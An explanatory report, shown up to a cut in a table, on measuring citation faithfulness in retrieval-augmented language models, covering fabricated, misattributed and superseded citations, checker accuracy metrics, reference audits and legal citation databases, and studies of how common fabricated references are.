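# Measuring citation faithfulness in retrieval-augmented language models

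## What a citation in a generated answer asserts and how it can fail

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. The large AI companies now build RAG into their chatbots, and commercial tools for legal and medical research depend on it. The answers usually include citations, which are markers or links that connect a piece of text to a document so that a reader can check the text without redoing the research. Measuring citation faithfulness means finding out how often such a check would succeed.

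The field is young and its terms are not settled. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers on generated text that comes with evidence, 96 of them from 2024, and found closely related work called citation, attribution or quotation. They also point out that a standard RAG system produces no citations unless its designers add them.

### From the query to the citation marker

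Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) describe a typical system in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. It answers questions from Wikipedia, which the researchers split into passages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), each preceded by its page title. For each question, a keyword search picks 30 passages, another model reorders them by relevance, and the top five go into the prompt, the text the language model reads before it writes. The language model, Cohere's Command-R+, predicts which passages are relevant and which it should cite. It then drafts an answer without citations and rewrites it with numbered markers that point to the five passages.

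Errors can start with a false premise in the query. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford test of commercial legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool found a real case and attributed it to him. Retrieval can also fail when the query is sound. For a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, the same tool relied on a source defining moral turpitude, an unrelated idea with a similar name. An overruled decision can also match the wording of a question as closely as the decision that replaced it, so outdated law can enter the prompt before the model starts writing.

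An excerpt can leave out the sentence that qualified it, and summaries add their own errors. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced mistakes through three open-source "deep research" systems, in which several model-driven agents search, summarize and write a long report. Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes, including dropped citations and invented content, in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled sentences. In one of the systems, an agent that condensed all the documents from a search together made mistakes in 62%. The model may also misread the text it is given. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool said a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the game Second Life, when the passage only reported an announcement by the defendant.

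*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) describes three ways to add citations to a generated answer. The model can write the answer and citations together, it can select the evidence before writing, or a separate step can look for sources after the answer is finished. A correct answer can still have the wrong citations. In the paper's example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. An answer giving that date needs to cite both documents, because a reader given only one cannot verify it.

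Whether a model can cite something that does not exist depends mostly on the form of the citation. A model has little room to invent a source when it cites by number from a list of retrieved documents. Wallat and colleagues never saw Command-R+ cite a number outside its five passages. But a model that writes out a web address or case name itself can make one up, even with web search. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten models and agents with web search. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses they cited were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. Even a tool that links to real documents can invent part of one. Westlaw's tool, for example, cited a paragraph that the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure do not contain.

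### Three assertions in one marker

A reader who sees a citation assumes that the source exists, that it says what the answer attributes to it, and that it still holds. Any of these assumptions can be false. A non-existent citation points to a work, case or provision that was never published. A misattribution points to a real source that does not support the claim attached to it. A superseded source is real and once held, but has since been overruled, repealed, retracted or replaced by something newer on the point in question.

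Suppose a tenant in the invented state of Westmark asks about withholding rent while the heating is broken, and a research tool gives this answer (the cases are invented too):

> A tenant may stop paying rent thirty days after giving the landlord written notice of a serious defect (*Harlow v. Pine Street Holdings*, 2011). The tenant must pay the withheld rent into a court account (*Ortega v. Millbrook Estates*, 2014). A landlord cannot evict a tenant who withholds rent in this way (*Dunn v. Castell*, 1998).

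No court ever decided *Harlow*. *Ortega* is a real decision, but it allowed a tenant to use a court account and did not require it. *Dunn* held what the answer says it held, but Westmark's supreme court overruled it in 2019. The answer's three sentences look equally reliable to the tenant.

Each fault requires different evidence to detect. A catalogue lookup exposes the fault in *Harlow* in seconds but won't reveal the faults in the other two. Someone has to read *Ortega* to notice the difference between "may" and "must". Reading *Dunn* won't reveal its problem, because the 1998 text fully supports the sentence and the problem arose twenty-one years later, in another document. Finding it requires a record of later events, such as a retraction notice in science or, in law, a citator, which tracks how later cases and statutes have treated a decision.

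So the error rate of this answer is one in three, two in three or three in three, depending on how thorough the check is. Published figures also depend on what the researchers checked. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 citations from a RAG tool for clinicians and confirmed none as fabricated. That is a good result on whether the references exist, but they did not test whether the references support the tool's clinical claims.

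Misattribution varies in severity. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of invented content in long conversations, describes a model that credited SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists and the model had its details right, but its authors wanted answers that would not change over time. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) grades an unrelated, misreported or contradicted source as a major error, and a claim that overreaches a partly supportive source as a minor one. Human authors also make these errors. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) reports an earlier manual estimate that put all such errors in academic papers at 25.4% and major errors at 11.9%.

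Outdated law can also enter an answer through a source that is still current. In one answer that Magesh and colleagues examined, Lexis+ AI cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that had not been overturned. But the answer relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Checking whether *Reynolds* was still good law would not have revealed the problem. Their study labels both overruled and misread authorities "misgrounded", so its headline rates do not separate the two. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, on health misinformation, broadens the question from whether a source is current to whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose, including its study design and the population it covers. A current study can still be weak, but that concerns the quality of the source rather than the faithfulness of the citation.

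Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for several different properties. In much of the work on RAG, it means that the cited document supports the statement. Hirsch and colleagues call a sentence faithful if it follows from the material the agent received, regardless of what the agent then cites. Wallat and colleagues add the condition that the document influenced what the model wrote, a narrower property that this report calls causal reliance. This report uses "citation faithfulness" broadly, to mean that the source exists, supports the claim and still holds. A source supports a claim if a reader would accept that, according to the source, the claim is true. The source may be mistaken, so an answer can be false even when its citation is faithful.

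### Statements, claims and what to count

Checking support requires identifying the words a citation is attached to, which are often less than a full sentence. Wallat and colleagues give an example answer which says that the emperor penguin is the tallest or biggest penguin in the world, with one citation marker directly after "tallest". The statement, meaning the words that carry the citation, is only "tallest". The claim is the full proposition those words express in context, that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. A page about the tallest building matches the statement but does not support the claim. This problem arises in practice, since the median statement that Command-R+ cited was four tokens long. Whole sentences can also depend on context. In the Westmark answer, "in this way" stands for written notice, a thirty-day wait and payment into court, which a checker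 cannot determine from the last sentence alone.

A sentence can also make several claims. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of small models that check biomedical citations, discusses a sentence saying that four treatments reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. The cited source covers two of the treatments. The study's model answered "partial agreement", which counted as an error because the benchmark's official label was neutral. If the sentence had been split into four claims, it would have scored two out of four.

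The reported failure rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per citation or per answer, even when everyone agrees on which citations are bad. If ten answers have ten citations each and ten of the hundred citations are bad, the rate per citation is 10%. The rate per answer, which is the share of answers with at least one bad citation, is 100% if every answer contains one and 10% if all ten are in the same answer.

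Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, found that about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. According to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), a statement passes if at least one source in the answer supports it, and an answer passes only if all its statements do. If statements failed independently with probability p, an answer of n statements would contain at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For five statements and p = 30%, that probability is 83%, well above the observed rate of nearly half. Either the answers were very short or, more likely, the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of them.

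The same formula penalizes longer answers. At a 5% failure rate per statement, 40% of ten-statement answers contain a fault, and 64% of twenty-statement answers do. Among the legal products that Magesh and colleagues tested, Westlaw's tool had the highest error rate per answer and wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. They name length as one contributor to its error rate. An error rate per claim, by contrast, does not account for length. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-5 made more claims than GPT-4o at a similar error rate, so its answers would have contained more errors in total.

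Failures can also be counted by citation. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, 13.0% of the article numbers that models cited led to the wrong paper, as did 20.3% of the clinical-trial numbers. Yet among the answers that met the benchmark's grounding requirement despite a wrong-paper citation, 73% also cited a source that did support them. Whether such an answer counts as a failure depends on which link the reader clicks. The results also depend on which claims are counted. Fan and colleagues divide by the claims that their software could extract and verify, and it extracts only claims that come with a reference, so a model that cites less has fewer claims tested.

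### Measuring the checker

Checking by hand is slow, so most studies use software to flag bad citations, and the software makes mistakes too. Suppose a checker goes through 1,000 citations of which 50 are bad. It flags 80, and 40 of those really are bad. The other 40 flags are false positives, or false alarms. The 10 bad citations that it passed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 40 out of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of bad citations that the checker caught, 40 out of 50, or 80%. (Some papers treat "supported" as the positive result, which swaps the meaning of these terms. And citation precision and citation recall, in spite of their names, grade the answer and not the checker.)

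Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 95% in this example, but a program that never flags anything would also score 95%.

Precision depends heavily on how common bad citations are. The checker above raises a false alarm on 4.2% of good citations. In a collection with only 5 bad citations in 1,000, at the same 80% recall, it would catch 4 of them and raise about 42 false alarms, for a precision of roughly 9%. If 30% of the citations were bad, its precision would be 89%. Precision measured on a benchmark full of errors is therefore a poor guide to how the tool would perform on a carefully edited document.

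Cohen's kappa deals with the problem of the program that never flags anything. It measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce, given how often each of them uses each label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, the checker flags 8% of citations and the true rate is 5%, so chance alone would give agreement on 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.95, or 87.8%. The observed agreement of 95% then gives a kappa of 0.59. For the program that flags nothing, chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0.

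Researchers also use kappa between people to check whether their categories are clear enough for reliable measurement. Magesh and colleagues had another labeler independently grade 48 of their legal answers, with raw agreement of 85.4% and a kappa of 0.77. Hirsch and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 between their human annotators, and 0.62 between the final human labels and their automated method, which matched those labels on 38 of 50 sentences (76%). With a sample that small, a few different verdicts would change the percentage noticeably.

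## Checking that a cited source exists

Non-existence is the easiest of the three faults to test for, because a checker only has to find a record of the source, not understand its contents. But the test often goes wrong. In 2026 one researcher checked the references of the same 50 papers twice and got a failure rate of 17.0% the first time and 0.14% the second.

### Looking up a scholarly reference

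A scholarly reference gives a title, authors, a venue and a year, and often an identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code that a publisher registers for a document. For the second check, İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, used this procedure:

1. Parse the reference into its title, its authors and any identifiers.
2. If it has a DOI, look the DOI up and fetch the title registered under it. If the two titles are at least 85% similar, accept the reference. If they are less than 50% similar, note that the DOI belongs to another work and keep searching.
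3. If it has a number from the preprint server arXiv, compare the cited title with the paper's latest title and with its first one, since authors sometimes rename their papers.
4. If neither identifier settles the matter, search for the title in Crossref and OpenAlex, two large indexes of publications. Accept a close match, but record a metadata error if an identifier failed earlier.
5. Sort the rest. A "partial match" has a best title similarity between 50% and 85%. An "identifier mismatch" has an identifier that leads to another work, and a title that turned up nowhere. "Not found" means that every lookup ran and no title reached 50%. "Not checked" means that a lookup failed or that the entry had too little text to search.
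6. For the partial matches, mismatches and references not found, compare the authors with those of the closest record, and then have a person read the entry.

The similarity score depends on how many single-character edits would turn one title into the other, so the titles of two different papers can score high. For example, "A Survey of Large Language Models for Medicine" and "A Survey of Large Language Models for Finance" score above 85%. İlter therefore required every substantive word of five or more letters in the cited title to have a close match in the record.

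A tool needs to distinguish "not found" from "not checked" because indexes time out and block automated requests. DBLP, an index of computer science papers, blocked all of the audit's queries. A tool that can only report "found" or "not found" would report a blocked query as a missing work, and İlter notes that some current tools wrongly flag real publications in this way. Web pages, software and datasets also need their own category, because scholarly indexes omit most of them.

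### Looking up a court case

US lawyers cite a case by volume, reporter (a series of books that publishes decisions) and page. "576 U.S. 644" is page 644 of volume 576 of the United States Reports, where *Obergefell v. Hodges* begins. CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, has a lookup service for such citations. The database covers about 18.1 million citations, according to the service's documentation, Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*. The service finds each citation in a block of text, corrects the reporter's abbreviation where necessary and returns a status code.

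A code of 200 means the database has a case at that citation. A 404 means the citation is well formed but the database has no case there, as with "1 U.S. 200". A 400 means the reporter is unknown, as in "33 Umbrella 422". A 300 means there are multiple matches. "1 H. 150" gets this code because "H." can abbreviate three different reporters, and two of them have a case on that page. The service looks up at most 250 citations per request and returns a 429 for each of the rest without checking it. A program that treats every code except 200 as a sign of a fake would therefore report the 251st citation in a long brief as invented, even though it was never looked up.

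The service ignores statutes, law journals and short forms such as "id.", and it needs a volume and a page number. The invented Westmark answer about withholding rent cited *Harlow v. Pine Street Holdings* by name and year only, so the service would return an empty list, which a carelessly written program could treat as meaning that no problems were found.

A 200 response confirms only that some case starts on that page, so the name needs checking too. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* But comparing names too strictly can reject real citations. In LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI a Fail Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), a reviewer tried a commercial checker that relies on CourtListener. The checker flagged the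 citations the reviewer had made up, but also real cases with abbreviations such as "Dep't" in their names, and real cases that had only a citation from the subscription service Westlaw.

Gaps in the database also cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues gave language models access to web search and the legal database CourtListener, then had them look for planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs. The excerpts contained 129 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, flagged 85 of these (65.9%) as fabricated. GPT-5 flagged 31 (24.0%), confirmed 24 through other searches and left 60 undecided, which was right given the evidence it had. A failed search is stronger evidence of fabrication in Canada, where the free database CanLII has nearly every court judgment since 2001.

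### How a rate of 17% became 0.14%

The first version of İlter's audit, from January 2026, covered 50 recent survey papers about large language models. It classified 939 of 5,514 citations (17.0%) as "phantoms" that led to no digital object. İlter attributed most of them to models that attach invented identifiers to correct titles. A reader then asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's own breakdown of failures. While checking, İlter found that the audit software had produced most of the phantoms, and withdrew the figure in the second version, from November 2026.

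The first audit read the references from PDF files, and text extracted from a PDF often loses its spaces. In one reference, the DOI 10.1145/3544548.3581340 ran straight into the word "URL" and a web address. The DOI search pattern allowed trailing letters and slashes, so the software looked up the whole string as one identifier, found no match, and recorded the DOI as invented. Of the 154 citations that the software labelled "broken links", 116 had extra text attached in this way and 33 were cut short. Titles without spaces also failed to match their records, and the audit counted pieces of tables and captions as references to works that nobody could find.

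The software also recovered no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Those 16 papers contain 3,079 references, a third of the total. The first version had described papers from four and a half months as covering 16 months, and had inferred a stable long-term rate that they didn't support.

For the second audit, İlter took the bibliographies of all 50 papers from their source files, which gave 9,281 references. He excluded 261 web pages, datasets and similar items, and 8 references that the software could not check, leaving 9,012. The software accepted 8,645 of these and found that another 41 were real works with a faulty identifier. A manual review of the remaining 326 found 13 fabricated references, or 0.14% of the 9,012 (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%).

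| What the 939 "phantoms" were | Number |
|---|---|
| Real works that the second audit verified automatically | 652 |
| Real works with a metadata error, web pages and similar items, or references not checked | 42 |
| References reviewed by hand, none of them fabricated | 37 |
| Text with no matching reference in the source files | 208 |

None of the 13 fabricated references was among those the first audit had flagged as phantoms, so its precision and recall were both zero. Nine of the 13 were in papers the audit had failed to read.

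The new figure also has weaknesses. An AI assistant prepared the verdicts, and one person made the final decisions without a second reviewer. For 280 of the 326 references, the verdict was based on the record the software had found and on general knowledge of the literature, without a new search. The software compared authors only when it could not confirm a reference's title, so it would have missed a reference that combined a real title with invented authors. The confidence interval is also too narrow because it treats references as independent, although 11 of the 13 fabrications come from two papers. A different sample of 50 surveys could easily have included no such papers, or several. But no plausible correction would bring the rate anywhere near 17%. Counting all four unresolved references as fabricated, for example, gives 0.19%.

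The second audit can also be used to calculate how well an automatic verdict detects fabrication. The software classified 49 references as "not found" or "identifier mismatch", the two verdicts that should indicate an invented source. Five of them were fabricated, giving a precision of 10% (5/49) and a recall of 38% (5/13). With only 13 fabrications, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from about 18% to 64%. The software classified the other eight fabrications as partial matches. Flagging partial matches as well would have caught all 13, but with 326 flags and a precision of 4%.

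The software raised a false alarm on only 44 of the other 8,999 references (0.5%), but fabrications were so rare that the false alarms still outnumbered them. Its accuracy was 99.4%, slightly worse than the 99.9% of a program that never flags anything, and its kappa was 0.16. It flagged 0.54% of references, nearly four times the true rate of fabrication, even though it missed most of the fabrications. A prevalence estimate based on its flags therefore needs correcting for both false alarms and missed fabrications.

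### References assembled from real parts

Most of the fabrications escaped detection because they resembled real publications. İlter calls nine of the 13 "chimeric references", meaning that they combine parts of real publications into a description of one that does not exist. One cites a paper titled "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling", by Zhang, Chen and Zhao, at the EMNLP conference in 2024. REPE is a real method, but it comes from "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners", which Zhu and five co-authors published at a different conference. The false reference also has a DOI with the correct publisher prefix.

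A correct identifier can make such a reference more convincing. Another of the nine cites Self-Refine, a real and well-known paper, under its true arXiv number, but invents the list of authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. A checker that only tests whether the number leads to a paper will accept the reference, even though it describes a different paper. A reader who follows the link will also find a paper called Self-Refine and will probably check no further.

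The identifier can also belong to an unrelated work. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 fabricated citations from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. A misused identifier was the main feature of four citations and a secondary feature of 29. One citation for a supposed paper on few-shot learning had a working arXiv number that led to a paper with a different title and different authors. Comparing titles easily exposes such a mismatch, but it works less well on a chimeric reference, whose title may be close enough to the real one to look like a typing error.

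Comparing author lists flagged only two of the nine chimeric references. For five of the nine, the title had changed so much that the search didn't find the real work, so there was no author list to compare. The comparison also flagged many genuine references. Of the 67 references with a similar title but different authors, four were fabricated.

Author lists can also be wrong for ordinary reasons. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined 828 references in computing education papers where the listed authors did not match the publisher's records. In 229 cases the printed paper was right and the publisher's data was wrong. When the papers had errors in the author field, the error was usually a missing author. A reference in İlter's corpus credited a *Nature* feature to "Jo, A.", apparently from the name of its illustrator, Paweł Jońca, which an automatic system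 had probably extracted.

A chimeric reference doesn't prove that a language model wrote it, because a person working from memory, or reference software filled from a bad source, could produce some of the same combinations. The two worst papers contain other signs of a language model. The same two invented co-authors appear on separate entries, one work lists "The AI Guy" as its author, and others list generic pairs such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa".

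### How common fabricated references are in published papers

The largest studies give very different rates, mostly because they counted different things. In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full-text articles. Of 125.6 million references, they checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed number. Software compared each reference with the record under its number, a language model screened out mismatches caused by formatting, and the team counted a remaining reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Review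 articles had the highest rate, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

Three reviewers who did not know the software's results checked 500 entries and estimated its precision at 91%. The design gave no estimate of recall, which was probably low because a wholly invented article has no PubMed number of its own and could be counted only if the reference carried another paper's number.

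Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the overall rate of fabricated references without judging individual ones. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv (a preprint server for biology), SSRN (mainly social science and law) and PubMed Central. The first search left 4.9% unmatched. Removing non-academic sources reduced this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again reduced it to 1.54%, before a final search in Google Scholar. Because some real works always remain unmatched, the team subtracted the unmatched rate from before language models were widely used. For example, if 1.0% of titles had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the estimate for 2025 would be 0.4%.

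By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues projected from this that the four collections would take in 146,932 fabricated references during 2025. The method depends on ordinary errors staying at their old rate. If authors now cite more obscure sources than they did in 2021, some of that change would count as fabrication. ArXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the team's reading.

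Other features of the method lower the estimate. It accepts any reference with a real title, even if the listed authors are wrong. It also accepts a title that Google Scholar lists as cited in several papers, so an invented reference counts as real once enough people have copied it. Ansari found one of the NeurIPS fabrications in an earlier version of another paper, which suggests that this happens.

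The two large studies can be compared almost directly for PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references there in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in the archive's open-access part in more than three years. The PubMed number requirement probably explains much of the gap, though a drifting baseline could explain some of it.

The NeurIPS figures come from GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software. It scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff checked every citation the software flagged. They confirmed 100 as probable fabrications, in 53 papers. Their definition of a fabrication was broader than those used in the two larger studies. One of the 100 would have passed a search by title because it cites a real paper, MuSR, but it leaves out two authors, adds another and names the wrong conference.

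| Study | References or papers examined | What counted as fabricated | Manual checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| İlter | 9,012 references in 50 arXiv surveys | No publication fits the title and authors | All 326 references that the software could not settle | 0.14% of references, in 4 of 50 papers |
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million references with a PubMed number | Title in none of four databases | 500 entries | One in 277 papers in early 2026 |
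| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references in four collections | Unmatched titles above the earlier rate | Many unmatched titles, to find the causes | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025 |
| Ansari, from GPTZero's data | 4,841 NeurIPS papers | Probable invention, including false details on a real title | Every flagged citation | 100 citations, in 1.1% of papers |
| Denny and colleagues | 113,588 references in computing education papers | Provably false details and no matching publication | 464 candidates | 2.3% of papers at one 2026 conference |

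In the 50 surveys, a rate of 0.14% per reference meant that 8% of papers had at least one fabrication. İlter found that fabrications clustered in a few papers, while Zhao and colleagues found that most of the growth came from papers with only a small share of unmatched references. The larger study is the better guide, since 50 papers are too few to show how fabrications are distributed across a literature.

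Review before publication removes few non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv pass its moderators. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the published journal versions, and 85.3% of those references remained. Corrections after publication are rare. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers that Topaz's team identified.

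### How well reference checkers perform

Several research groups and developers now offer software that checks a whole bibliography. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five such tools on 104 references from three documents. They had verified each one by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong DOIs, mismatched authors and works they could not trace.

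| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 47% |

About half of the flags were wrong, even though a third of the references had real problems. HalRef did no better than flagging references at random, perhaps because it was designed for papers in the layout of computational linguistics conferences. HalluCiteChecker had one of the lowest false alarm rates, 28%, but at that rate it would flag about 2,500 genuine references in the 50 surveys, which contain 13 fabrications. Many of the errors came from reading PDFs, as in the first version of İlter's audit, and from gaps in the databases.

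Larger benchmarks contain a much higher share of fabricated references than real bibliographies do. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) report in *MuninAI* that CiteAudit has 6,475 real references and 2,967 fabricated ones. Because 31% of its references are fabricated, a detector will show higher precision on CiteAudit than on an ordinary paper. CiteCheck, a research system distinct from the similarly named LawDroid product, detects invented citations by retrieving evidence about them. CiteTracer separates whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim, and classifies references as real, potential or hallucinated. According to Denny and colleagues, it uses fixed rules to compare the fields of a reference and a language model to judge ambiguous cases.

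Scores also depend on what a benchmark labels as hallucinated. Denny and colleagues classified their author mismatches using an adapted version of CiteTracer's categories, and 225 references fell into the "hallucination" group, mostly because an author was missing. They then applied a stricter test that required provably false details and repeated failed searches for the work. At the field's Technical Symposium, only 3 references from 2025 and 17 from 2026 met it. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) also distinguishes references to nonexistent papers from those to real papers with corrupted details. A checker that counts both as fabricated will report far more fabrication than one that counts only nonexistent papers.

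Liu and colleagues built a legal benchmark of 1,300 excerpts with five kinds of citation error. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search repeatedly, caught 82.8% of the errors, and 47.6% of its flags were correct. Nearly all the models tested found most of the non-existent cases and mismatched names. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that a database lookup can also expose these two kinds of error. The other three require the text of the opinion.

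### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected similar incidents in a public database, which contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 cases in October, some only suspected (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

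The total includes real cases that were misrepresented as well as invented ones. For the British immigration case *Munir*, Charlotin lists one fabricated decision and four real ones that the lawyer misrepresented. Nobody can turn the total into a rate, because a filing enters the database only after a court has noticed the problem and written about it, and nobody knows how many filings used AI. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easiest to search.

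The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin credits better models and tools and does not consider the total large. In May, Liu and colleagues had argued that the problem was not correcting itself. They gave 92 drafting prompts to eight successive default ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The share of citations that were invented or had the wrong case name fell from around 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, so the falling counts may reflect models that the experiment did not include. Courts may also have stopped remarking on every invented case.

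### Why systems that retrieve documents invent fewer sources

The rates for published papers and court filings are a poor guide to RAG systems because a person may correct or delete the model's references before publication or filing. Invented references are much more common without that review. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which between 19.9% and 91.4% of model-generated references did not exist. A RAG answer usually reaches its user without such review, but the model has real documents in its context when it writes.

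The strongest protection is to prevent the model from writing the reference itself. The system numbers the retrieved documents, the model writes only a number, and ordinary software replaces the number with the title and link from the database. If there are five documents, the software can reject a "6". Command-R+ uses this method, which is why it invented no sources in the earlier test. The model can still choose the wrong document, but that is a misattribution rather than an invented source.

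Fischer and colleagues tested this protection in Munin, an assistant that answers from a research group's own collection of papers. They gave it 300 references to nonexistent papers, checked every DOI it presented as coming from the collection, and found none that was fabricated. Zero out of 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. They also describe results for OpenScholar, a system that answers scientific questions from an index of 45 million papers. On biomedical questions, a leading model without retrieval invented most of the papers it cited, and the retrieval-based model did not.

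The protection weakens once a model can write links and identifiers itself. In a test of such models by Rao and colleagues, up to 13% of cited web addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine. Some of those addresses may once have worked, because the Wayback Machine does not hold every page.

Munin checks each of its answers for invented sources, using software that flags any web address, paper or "et al." surname that did not appear in the model's search results. This would catch a source that the model made up, but not a fabricated reference that it copied from the bibliography of a retrieved paper. Fabricated references in bibliographies have become more common.

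Checking that a cited paper exists can miss a wrong DOI, because the DOI may belong to a different real paper. DOIs look alike, and Fischer and colleagues cite a study of 931 papers in which models got the DOI wrong more often than any other field. If a tool for reading papers accepts only DOIs, a model without the right one tends to supply a plausible one. The system may then open the wrong paper and quote it accurately. Munin therefore lets the model request a paper by title, and it logs any DOI that didn't come from the user or an earlier search result.

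## Scoring whether the source supports the statement

A reference can pass every check in the previous section and still point to a document that doesn't support the claim. Detecting this requires comparing the document with the claim, and counting such failures first requires a rule for what counts as support.

### The "according to" test

Most research on the subject uses a rule from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A person reads a passage P and a statement s, then judges whether a typical reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". If so, s is "attributable to identified sources", and this report says that P supports s.

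Annotators apply the test to the full claim a statement makes in context, not just to its words. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out and the system replies "he was 25 years old", annotators test the claim that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A Wikipedia passage gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968), but not his age. It still supports the claim because a reader can work out his age from the dates.

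It is harder to decide how much a reader may add to what the source says. In another example from Rashkin and colleagues, a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Two annotators could read the passage correctly and still disagree about whether it supports the claim.

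### The 2023 audit of search engines

Two years later, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) published the first large human audit of citations in AI answers, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They put 1,450 queries to four commercial products. The queries included past Google searches, Reddit questions and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. They collected the answers in February and March 2023, and 34 trained annotators judged them sentence by sentence.

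They defined the two measures that the field still uses. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited sources, taken together, fully support. Every statement about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. A citation that fully supports its statement always counts. One that supports only part of it counts if the citations together support the whole statement and no single citation does.

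| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Rated usefulness (out of 5) | Word overlap with source (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
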